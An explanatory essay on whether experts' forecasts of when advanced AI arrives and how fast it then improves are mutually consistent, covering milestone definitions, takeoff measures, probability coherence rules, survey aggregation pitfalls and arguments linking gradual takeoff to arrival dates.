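# Are experts' beliefs about when advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves consistent with each other?

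## Arrival dates, takeoff speed and what it means for beliefs to fit together

People who forecast advanced artificial intelligence mostly answer two questions: when machines will match humans across a broad range of work, and how fast AI, or the world around it, will change after that. Researchers have long asked the first question in polls. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Four decades later, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked each respondent both questions. Respondents first gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machines. Then, assuming such machines exist, they gave the chance that machines far better than any human at most professions would follow within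 two years and within thirty.

People can predict when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve without checking that their answers fit together. Suppose an engineer expects human-level AI in 2035. When an interviewer asks her about 2040, she describes better medical software, more driverless lorries and an economy growing at 3% a year. Later in the interview, she says it would take two or three years to get from human-level AI to something far beyond human ability. Together, her answers imply vastly superhuman machines by 2038 and an ordinary world two years later. She may never have compared her answers, or she may have a good explanation. For example, she might think such machines would take a long time to change anything outside a data centre, or she might have been picturing a 2040 in which AI had come late.

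### Milestones and arrival dates

An arrival date, which forecasters usually call a timeline, is the year AI reaches a stated milestone. Takeoff speed is how fast AI's capability, or its effect on the world, grows after a stated milestone. The lag is the time between two milestones, which for the engineer is two or three years.

All three depend on which milestone the speaker has in mind, and the same name can refer to different milestones. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. They later thought they should have specified what "most" meant. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept the name but defined it much more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about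 full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both of their definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part test, which *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, criticizes as both too strict and too lenient. The test requires robotic skills that an AI could lack while doing any remote job, but it doesn't require the ability to pursue long projects, so an AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Superintelligence is a higher threshold than any version of AGI. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

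Loose definitions of AGI distort reported beliefs about takeoff as well as dates. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, points out in her Planned Obsolescence blog post *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder kind of AGI. This makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is, because they measure it from an earlier point. Two people could expect the same sequence of events and still report "2028, then a slow takeoff" and "2033, then a fast one".

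### Three ways to measure takeoff

The oldest measure of takeoff speed is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020), he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, and the estimated speed depends on which one is measured. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives only about a 40% chance that going from 20% to 100% takes less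 than a year, even on assumptions that favour speed. Yet his best guess is that going from AGI to superintelligence takes less than a year, unless people choose to go slower.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past twenty years. She supposes that AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would then happen in each calendar year. On the fast view, there would be few at first, while AI improves itself in software, and then centuries' worth within months or less. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI can strongly accelerate its own development only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on. This would still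 transform the world within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect AI to make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down, which amounts to no takeoff.

The remaining measure is world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known version in February 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles (and, likewise, over eight years before it does so over two). If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval, and one that took a few years would count as "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. AI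 Impacts searched the historical record for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling that took four times as long, and found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC.

These measures can give different results for the same future. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts tiny, even steady progress may barely affect total output until AI is close to transforming everything, and then output leaps. A commenter on it replied with an example in which human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, from 1/81 to 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1 and then 3. Total output first doubles within a single year in the last step, from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, it rises from 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in the human part completes the doubling. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test,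 but the result depends on AI's growth rate. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans, and the previous four years would have added only about 12% to the total. The takeoff would then be fast by the same test, even with no sudden jump in the technology.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads work at the AI Futures Project, objects to using economic output to judge either arrival dates or takeoff speed. One of his examples bears directly on consistency. Cotra has defined "transformative AI" as software that would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten, assuming people use it wherever it is profitable. Anyone who gives a date for that milestone is therefore also making a claim about later growth. If the engineer's 2035 referred to this kind of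 AI, her 3% growth in 2040 would need a special explanation, such as people choosing not to use the software.

The terms "short", "long", "fast" and "slow" are also easy to mix up. The online essay *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* recommends "gradual" and "sudden" for takeoff and keeps "short" and "long" for arrival.

### What "I expect it in 2035" means

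A forecaster who says "2035" rarely means that year and no other. Behind the number there is usually a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of belief over all the years in which the event might happen, with some left over for never. The engineer's might look like this:

| Human-level AI arrives | Chance | | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 20% | ████ | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 30% | ██████ | 50% |
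| 2036–2040 | 15% | ███ | 65% |
| 2041–2050 | 15% | ███ | 80% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | ████ | 100% |

Her median is the end of 2035, when the running total reaches 50%. The chance that AI arrives in 2035 itself is only about 6%, if she spreads the 30% evenly over its five years. There is a 35% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2040. The ordinary 2040 she described may be a fair picture of that 35%, but it cannot be her picture of 2040 as a whole unless she also thinks that human-level AI changes little.

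The median differs from the mode, which is the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the group's old modal year with the median-based output of its newer model. Some of the change of mind the newspapers reported came from this switch from mode to median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the group published its scenario *AI 2027*.

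Summarizing a group's forecasts also requires combining individual answers. Müller and Bostrom reported the median of respondents' 50% years for HLMI, which was 2040. The average was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled it up. Neither figure counts the seven people who ticked "never".

Grace and colleagues instead combined whole distributions. They fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each participant gave, then averaged the curves year by year. The resulting aggregate forecast may not match anyone's opinion. For example, if one researcher gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2035 and another gives 10%, the aggregate gives 50%, so its median is 2035 even though neither researcher's median is that year.

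Aggregates also don't show which beliefs belong to the same person. For example, half of a group might expect AI in 2030 with a takeoff lasting a decade, while the other half expects it in 2060 with a takeoff lasting weeks. Both views are coherent. But if the dates and takeoff speeds are averaged separately, a reader could easily pair the early date with the fast takeoff, a combination that no one in the group holds. In practice, two averages may not even come from the same people. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about the HLMI date, but asked only about 300 each question about what follows HLMI. Group averages can therefore suggest or conceal an inconsistency without showing whether any individual is inconsistent.

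### Consistency and accuracy

Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together, and accurate if they match what happens. Someone who is sure that AI will never reach human level, and therefore expects 2040 to resemble today, is consistent but may be wrong. If beliefs are inconsistent, at least one must be false, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. For example, "human-level AI will exist in 2035", "superintelligence will follow within three years" and "there will be no superintelligence in 2040" cannot all be true. Probability forecasts, such as a 50% chance, are not simply true or false, but they must also follow rules to be consistent when one event depends on another.

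80,000 Hours says AI researchers' survey answers are inconsistent and have already been proved wrong. It cites forecasts like one from 2022, when researchers expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027; it could do so by 2024 at the latest. It calls the answers inconsistent because researchers expected the automation of all occupations to come decades after the automation of all tasks, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Unlike the Python error, this gap was open to criticism as soon as the researchers answered, and it would have been just as odd if every forecast about Python had come true.

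Checking consistency is useful because it doesn't require waiting until 2040 to see whether the forecasts were right. But a person can fix an inconsistency by changing the more accurate belief, and end up further from the truth. A pair of beliefs can also be unusual without being inconsistent. The essay that proposed the terms "gradual" and "sudden" allows for both a gradual takeoff that comes late and a sudden one that comes soon, since each follows from a possible view of how hard AI is to build.

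### Plans that depend on both beliefs

The arrival date gets most of the attention, but the AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast. Plans generally need both forecasts. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a proposal for regulating AI in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios, in *First look* (2026), quoted the aim of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The proposal is urgent because of the belief that superintelligence is near, and it stretches out development because of the belief that the process would otherwise be over very quickly. A government that accepted the early date but expected a takeoff lasting thirty years would have much less reason to sign such a deal.

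Some safety strategies depend on a belief about how AGI's arrival date and takeoff speed are connected. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better still, if it were possible. It argues for an early start on the grounds that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, partly because only a few leading laboratories would have to coordinate. Someone who accepted the early date and preferred a slow takeoff, but rejected the link between them, would no longer have this argument for hurrying.

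Policymakers who don't trust any single forecast can test their plans against several. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios for this, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI greatly accelerates progress. The effects in each scenario still have to be ones that could plausibly follow from its pace of progress.

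Investors face the same problem. If AI output triples every year until it equals human output in 2035, as in the arithmetic above, it is only a ninth of human output in 2033 and about 1% in 2031. An investor who believed this would expect most of the revenue to arrive very late, and would not read weak sales in 2031 as a sign that the date was wrong. An investor who expected the same date but thought AI would then spread slowly through the economy would expect to wait much longer for the revenue, and should pay less for the same company today.

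## What probability theory requires of the two beliefs

The engineer expects human-level AI in 2035 and something far beyond it two or three years later. Whether these estimates are consistent with her picture of an ordinary 2040 depends on probabilities she hasn't stated. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For the engineer, this would be a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of arrival date and lag, such as human-level AI in 2033 and superintelligence four years later.

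To be coherent, beliefs about arrival and takeoff must meet two kinds of conditions. Some are equations. In Hess and Levine's weather example, the chance of warm rain plus the chance of cold rain must equal the chance of rain. Other conditions only set limits. Someone who thinks warmth is 80% likely and rain is 70% likely must think warm rain is at least 50% likely, because otherwise the chance of warmth or rain would exceed 100%.

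### Milestones that need other milestones

If milestone B cannot happen without milestone A, then B has happened by a given year only in futures where A has happened too. So for every year t:

P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t)

The engineer gave human-level AI a 65% chance by the end of 2040. If she thinks superintelligence must come after it, she can give superintelligence at most a 65% chance by then, and her median date for superintelligence can't be earlier than 2035. The two chances may be equal, since she might expect both milestones in the same year.

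This rule applies only if B requires A. HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, includes physical tasks, but superintelligence in the AI Futures Model does not, so superintelligence could arrive while robots are still worse than people at plumbing. A forecaster can therefore consistently think superintelligence is more likely than HLMI by 2040.

### Adding the lag to the arrival date

The date of the later milestone is the arrival date plus the lag. If the engineer were certain of a three-year lag, she could get her superintelligence forecast by moving every date in her table three years later. She gave human-level AI a 56% chance by the end of 2037 (50% by 2035, then 3% for each of the next two years), so she would have to give superintelligence a 56% chance by the end of 2040.

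Few people are certain of the lag, and many would expect a different lag if AI came early than if it came late. The general rule allows for both. For each possible arrival year, multiply the chance of arrival in that year by the chance that the lag would then be short enough, and add up the results:

P(B by t) = sum over all years a of [ P(A in year a) × P(lag ≤ t − a, given A in year a) ]

So a forecaster's beliefs about the arrival date and the lag determine her beliefs about the later date, provided she also has a view on how the lag depends on the arrival date. Likewise, her beliefs about the two dates, and how they depend on each other, determine her beliefs about the lag.

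It is tempting to do this sum with medians, but medians don't add. Suppose a forecaster thinks A will arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2060, with chances of 40%, 20% and 40%. She thinks the lag will be either 1 year (60%) or 30 years (40%), whatever the arrival date. Her median arrival date is 2040 and her median lag is 1 year, which suggests 2041 for B. Her actual beliefs about B are these:

| | Lag of 1 year (60%) | Lag of 30 years (40%) |
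|---|---|---|
| A in 2030 (40%) | B in 2031: 24% | B in 2060: 16% |
| A in 2040 (20%) | B in 2041: 12% | B in 2070: 8% |
| A in 2060 (40%) | B in 2061: 24% | B in 2090: 16% |

By 2041 the running total is only 36%. It passes 50% in 2060, so that is her median for B. She could truthfully answer "2040", "one year" and "2060" to three questions in a row, and an interviewer would probably think she had contradicted herself.

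Subtracting her median dates is misleading in the same way. She thinks a one-year lag is more likely than not and gives no chance to a lag of twenty years, but subtracting 2040 from 2060 would suggest that she expects a twenty-year takeoff.

Cost estimators run into the same problem. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), works through the example of a drone programme. Adding up the most likely cost of each of seven components gives $2.47 billion for 32 aircraft. When GAO simulated the total using the full range of each component's cost, the midpoint was $2.61 billion, and there was only about a 15% chance that $2.47 billion would be enough. Much of the difference comes from components that could overrun by far more than they could underrun. Software, for instance, would most likely cost about $36 million per aircraft but could cost anywhere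 from $32 million to $53 million. AI forecasts usually have a similar long tail toward later dates.

Unlike medians, averages can be added. In the example above, the average arrival date is 2044 and the average lag is 12.6 years, so the average date for B is between 2056 and 2057. But an average doesn't exist for anyone who gives some chance to "never", and a few very late answers can dominate an average, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

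### When nobody has asked how the lag depends on the date

An interviewer who asks about the arrival date and the lag separately learns nothing about the link between them. The separate answers still put limits on the later date. If A arrives by year a and the lag is at most l years, then B arrives by a + l. If A arrives after a and the lag is longer than l, B must arrive after a + l. It follows that:

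P(A by a) + P(lag ≤ l) − 1 ≤ P(B by a + l) ≤ P(A by a) + P(lag ≤ l)

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The limits are often very far apart because they cover every possible link between date and lag, including some very strange ones. For example, if someone's median date is 2035 and her median lag is three years, both probabilities are 50%, and the formula allows any chance from 0% to 100% that B arrives by 2038.

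There are usually many ways to split the same total, such as 2035 plus three years or 2030 plus eight, and each split gives its own pair of limits. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what the best possible limits are, and two others independently showed in 1982 that they are the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit over all the splits. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) proves that these limits cannot be improved without knowing something about the link. The paper applies the result to medicine, where a trial can show how patients fare with a drug and how they fare without it, but not how much the drug changes things for any one person, because no patient is in both groups. A survey that asks some researchers the date question and others the takeoff question has much the same gap.

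In the example with 2030, 2040 and 2060, splitting 2041 into 2040 plus one year gives a lower limit of 20% for B by 2041. Splitting it into 2041 plus zero years gives an upper limit of 60%, because the lag is never zero. Different links between date and lag produce both extremes:

| Link between date and lag | When B arrives | B by 2041 | Median for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival brings short lags | 2031 (40%), 2041 (20%), 2090 (40%) | 60% | 2041 |
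| No link | The six dates in the table above | 36% | 2060 |
| Early arrival brings long lags | 2041 (20%), 2060 (40%), 2061 (40%) | 20% | 2060 |

However the date and the lag are linked, the median must fall between 2041 and 2061. That range spans twenty years, even though the forecaster has stated her complete beliefs about the date and about the lag.

In worse cases, full distributions for the date of A and the lag between A and B can leave the chance of B by a particular year completely open. In one of Zhang and Richardson's examples, put in terms of AI, A is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next twenty years, and the lag is equally likely to have any length up to twenty years. If date and lag are unrelated, the chance that B arrives within twenty years is 50%. If the lag is shorter the later A arrives, so that the two always add up to exactly twenty years, the chance is 100%.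 If they nearly always add up to slightly more than twenty, it is close to 0%. To narrow down the chance, a forecaster needs a view about causes, such as whether the conditions that would bring AI early would also make it improve quickly.

### Conditional and unconditional answers

Many statements about takeoff describe what will happen if AI arrives, or if it arrives in a certain year. The law of total probability connects such statements to unconditional ones:

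P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The unconditional answer is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it has to lie between them. Suppose the engineer, still certain of a three-year lag, is 80% confident that growth in 2040 will be ordinary. She gives a 44% chance that superintelligence won't exist by the end of that year. Even if growth is ordinary in every future without superintelligence, those futures account for only 44 of her 80 percentage points. The other 36 must come from the 56% of futures with superintelligence, so she has to think ordinary growth is at least 64% likely if superintelligence exists by then.

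Superintelligence that arrives in 2039 or 2040 might come too late to affect growth in the period, but it accounts for only six of the 56 points. If she counts all six as ordinary growth, she still needs 30 of the remaining 50. That is a 60% chance of ordinary growth in a world that has had superintelligence for at least two years. She may well believe this, but she probably didn't realize her answers committed her to it.

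Mistaking a conditional answer for an unconditional one can make a consistent person look inconsistent. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates the time from a superhuman coder to wildly superhuman AI. A superhuman coder is an AI that matches the best human programmers while being much faster and cheaper. The forecast assumes that it arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario. Anyone who adds the forecast's lag to a 2032 arrival date is assuming that the lag would be the same five years later, when there might be far more computing power and quite different rules. To get an unconditional lag, a forecaster would need to estimate the lag for each possible arrival year, then average those lags, weighting each by the probability of its year.

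### Contradictions, conflicts and tensions

A forecaster contradicts herself if no joint probability distribution fits her answers. For example, she might give a 70% chance of superintelligence by 2040 and a 65% chance of human-level AI by then, while agreeing that superintelligence cannot come first. One of these numbers has to change, and she can see that without learning anything more about AI.

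By contrast, whether the engineer's expectation of an ordinary 2040 conflicts with her other answers depends on how quickly she thinks superintelligence would transform the economy. If she thinks it would take only a couple of years, her answers contradict each other. If she thinks factories, regulators and customers would delay the change for a decade, they are consistent. A critic who assumes the faster change and calls her inconsistent, without asking whether she assumes it too, has shown only that her answers conflict with the critic's own assumption.

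Other pairs of beliefs are only in tension. They are consistent with each other and with everything else the forecaster accepts, but they need an unusual explanation. Suppose the forecaster in the example above had given 2041 as her median for B. This is possible only if she gives a one-year lag at least an 83% chance when A arrives by 2040, and at most a 25% chance when A arrives in 2060. She may have a theory that explains this difference, but it seems more likely that she simply added one year to 2040.

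Vague wording can also make a conflict look more serious than it is. An expert might say that advanced AI will probably arrive by 2035, that superintelligence will probably follow within three years, and that superintelligence will probably not arrive by 2038. If "probably" means 60%, these statements are consistent, because the first two guarantee only a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2038 and the third allows up to 40%.

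### Groups and their members

These rules apply to one person's beliefs, and a group's combined answers can break them even if every member is coherent. The simplest case involves yes-or-no opinions. *Paradoxes*, an introduction to how groups combine judgements, describes a panel of climate experts split into three equal camps. The same pattern works for AI:

| | Human-level AI by 2035? | If so, superintelligence by 2038? | Superintelligence by 2038? |
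|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Final third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three majority opinions contradict each other, even though every expert on the panel is consistent. A journalist who reported these majorities would wrongly portray the experts as unable to reason.

Taking the median of experts' probabilities causes a similar problem. Suppose three experts divide the future into arrival before 2035, arrival from 2035 to 2050, and anything later. Each gives 80% to a different period and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every period is then 10%, so the medians add up to 30% instead of 100%. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a theorem that explains why averages are safer. If there are more than two possible outcomes, only a weighted average with the same weights for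 every event can combine opinions event by event, keep any opinion that all the experts share, and always give a coherent result.

Even averages can mislead when a survey includes conditional questions. Suppose one expert gives 90% to early arrival and 90% to a fast takeoff, another gives 10% to each, and neither sees any link between the two. They then give 81% and 1% to both happening. The group's averages are 50% for early arrival and 41% for both, which implies an 82% chance of a fast takeoff if AI arrives early. But if asked for that conditional chance directly, the experts would answer 90% and 10%, which average 50%. The averages of the unconditional answers also suggest a strong link between early arrival and fast takeoff that neither expert believes in. Dietrich and List discuss the general problem that averaging doesn't preserve independence, even if every member of the group accepts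 it.

Averages can also be inconsistent for a simpler reason, which is that people answered different questions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example in which three judges each estimate the probability of two of the following: one event, a second event, and both together. Each judge's estimates are coherent, but the averages are 10% for the second event and 20% for both together, and two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. One judge gave 40% to both together but gave no estimate for the second event, which would have had to be at least 40% to be coherent.

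The rule that a milestone can't be more likely than one it requires is more robust. If B requires A and every member of a group gives B a probability no higher than A's, the group's average for B can't exceed its average for A, and the same is true of its medians. So if the same people answered both questions and their averages or medians break the rule, at least one person broke it too. This doesn't follow if different people answered each question, although with large random samples a big gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

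A coherent aggregate forecast, on the other hand, proves very little about whether each person's beliefs are coherent. Suppose one person gives a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 60% chance of superintelligence by then. These forecasts are incoherent if superintelligence cannot come first. If another person gives 80% and 40%, the averages are 60% and 50%, which are coherent even though the first person's forecasts are not.

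### Why coherence matters, and how much of it people can manage

The traditional argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose a man gives superintelligence a 60% chance by 2040 but gives human-level AI, which has to come first, only a 50% chance by then. He would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if superintelligence exists by 2040, and he would consider 50 cents a fair price for selling a ticket that pays $1 if human-level AI does. If a bookmaker sells him the first ticket and buys the second from him, he is down 10 cents before either bet is settled.

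| By the end of 2040 | He receives | He pays out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exists | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| Human-level AI only | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| Both exist | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |

He loses whatever happens, and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey in 1926. A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability. In 1955, two mathematicians independently proved that, roughly, nobody can construct one against odds that obey those rules.

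One obvious objection is that the man can refuse to bet. Another is that a generous or careless bookmaker might take the opposite side of both bets and hand him a certain profit. People may also accept each of two bets but reasonably refuse the pair: someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus can afford to risk $2 on either bet, but not on both. Many philosophers therefore treat the lost money as a symptom of the underlying problem, which is that the man judges each bet fair when the two together plainly are not. Ramsey himself objected that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". This version of the argument still assumes that a person's beliefs are closely connected to the bets she would consider fair.

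Hess and Levine describe another argument, which doesn't involve betting. It rests on a theorem about scoring rules that reward forecasters for stating their true beliefs. Under any such rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. For example, the rule might penalize a forecaster by the square of the difference between each probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. If the man changes his 50% and 60% to 55% and 55%, his total penalty falls from 0.61 to 0.605 if neither milestone is reached, from 0.61 to 0.505 if only human-level AI is, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if both are. The guaranteed improvement is only 0.005. He could improve his score far more by finding out which of his two numbers was further off, but the theorem doesn't show which one that is.

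However, nobody can be fully coherent, because that requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. Since a statement can't be more probable than what follows from it, a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Coherence is also hard to check. Predd and colleagues note that testing a set of forecasts for coherence is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known fast method works in every case, though a computer can do it easily when there are only a few events.

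Philosophers have responded by lowering the standard. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed that a reasoner should only have to respect an implication once she has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues ask that no trading strategy a computer could run efficiently should be able to make unlimited profits from a reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. They construct an algorithm that meets this standard, but describe it as impractical. Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that becoming less irrational is still worthwhile because it generally makes beliefs more accurate and better guides to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, however, that for most people, trying to remove every inconsistency would be "both hopeless and counterproductive".

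Limited ability excuses some mistakes about AI better than others. A forecaster who adds her medians and gets 2041 instead of 2060 has made an understandable mistake, because nobody can combine two distributions in their head. The man with the two tickets only had to compare 60% with 50%. He may never have thought about the two numbers together, but once someone shows him both, limited ability doesn't excuse him for keeping them.

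## Does a fast takeoff go with early or late arrival?

Whether an early arrival should go with a short lag or a long one depends on what speeds up or slows down AI research. One well-known argument holds that AGI, which here means AI capable enough to set off explosive growth, should arrive sooner if takeoff is gradual than if it is sudden. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* credits this argument to the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris.

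### Help from early systems

In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes useful well before it reaches the threshold for advanced AI. Companies use it to speed up their own research, its profits attract investment and chips, and people whose jobs it takes over can work on AI instead. In a sudden takeoff, AI is not much use until it crosses the threshold, so researchers have to reach that point without its help.

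Suppose AGI needs 100 units of research and people can do 10 units a year. Without AI tools, they need ten years. If AI tools let them do 20% more each year than the year before, they do 10 units in the first year, 12 in the second and 14.4 in the third, and they reach 100 just after the end of the sixth. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses a much more detailed model and also finds that AGI arrives sooner when the work of pre-AGI systems is counted.

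The argument works only if certain things are the same in both futures, and a commenter on the essay asked which things. If the total amount of research is the same, including research by AI, AI tools replace human effort and AGI arrives no sooner. If only the amount of human research is the same, the AI's work adds to it and AGI arrives sooner. If investors follow the same rules in both futures, early profits also pay for more researchers and chips, which brings AGI sooner still. The essay's title gained its words about AGI difficulty after this exchange.

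Another reply was that extra investment makes no difference if researchers in the sudden future already have all the money they can use. Early profits would then bring no benefit, but AI tools could still speed up the research directly, unless adding AI researchers also made no difference.

One commenter further objected that fixing the difficulty of AGI isn't enough. The forecaster also has to decide which milestone the two futures reach at the same time, before counting any help from early systems. The commenter worked through two starting assumptions. Times in the table are in years from now, and "halfway AI" is half as hard to build as AGI.

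| Starting assumption | AGI in the gradual future | AGI in the sudden future |
|---|---|---|
| Both reach AGI in year 20 | Year 20 | Year 20 |
| The same, with help from early systems | Year 10 | Year 20 |
| Both reach halfway AI in year 20 | Year 30 | Year 20 |
| The same, with help from early systems | Year 25 | Year 20 |

Under the assumption about halfway AI, AGI follows immediately in the sudden future but requires ten more years of work in the gradual one. Early systems bring halfway AI forward by ten years in the gradual future but bring AGI forward by only five, so AGI still arrives first in the sudden future. These amounts are arbitrary. If early systems had also brought AGI forward by ten years, it would have arrived at the same time in both futures. The order depends on whether early systems save more time than the extra work adds.

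Stefan Schubert offered a simpler counterexample. If AGI arrived tomorrow in a sudden takeoff, it would be hard to imagine a gradual takeoff that got there sooner. The reply was that these futures differ in how difficult AGI is, since people already know enough to build it in only one of them. This answers the counterexample but makes the argument less useful to forecasters, because nobody knows how difficult AGI is. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had argued over much the same point. Yudkowsky, who expects a very fast takeoff, objected that the date when superintelligence comes within reach depends on one's beliefs about how intelligence scales. In his version of the graph, the gradual curve starts to rise shortly before the sudden one peaks, and reaches the top later.

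### Cause and evidence

Shlegeris reconciled the two sides by arguing that slow takeoffs cause AGI to arrive sooner but are evidence that it will arrive later. If takeoff is going to be gradual, AI should be doing impressive things, such as earning a trillion dollars a year, some time before AGI. If it isn't doing them yet, AGI is probably not close. But if takeoff is going to be sudden, the absence of these achievements is much weaker evidence that AGI is far off, and AGI could arrive soon.

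Both claims can be true of the same forecaster:

| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wait if AGI is easy | 4 years | 5 years |
| Wait if AGI is hard | 15 years | 20 years |
| Chance that AGI is easy, given what AI can do today | 20% | 80% |
| Average wait | 12.8 years | 8 years |

Whether AGI is easy or hard to build, it comes sooner with a gradual takeoff. But someone who became convinced that takeoff would be gradual should still expect a longer wait, because a gradual takeoff would mean that AGI is probably hard. This result depends on how strongly takeoff speed indicates difficulty. If a sudden takeoff meant only a 40% chance that AGI is easy, the average wait in that case would be 14 years, and gradual takeoff would go with earlier arrival.

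Shlegeris judged that the evidence outweighs the causal effect, so arguments for a fast takeoff should make people expect AGI sooner. He thought this explained why the people he knew who believed in slow takeoffs also tended to expect AGI late.

The evidence has changed since he made the argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A gradual takeoff should produce early results like these, so someone who expects one now has less reason to conclude that AGI is far away.

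### Chips, insights and hard problems

A sudden takeoff could come early if AI needs only modest abilities to start improving itself. AI would then reach that point before most businesses found it worth adopting. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes another possibility, that AGI might depend on a single missing insight. Takeoff would then be sudden whenever someone had the insight, which could be next year or in 2060.

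If the insight came late, far more computing power might be available to exploit it. A compute overhang is a stock of chips that could run much more capable AI if the software existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that AGI is more likely to bring a slow takeoff if it comes soon, because the overhang would be smaller. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists ways the overhang could grow, including a breakthrough in chip technology, a sudden flood of investment, and a ban on large training runs while factories kept making chips. Even with an overhang, delay might still gain time overall. One commenter guessed that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress, so pausing work on algorithms for six months would lose only three months later.

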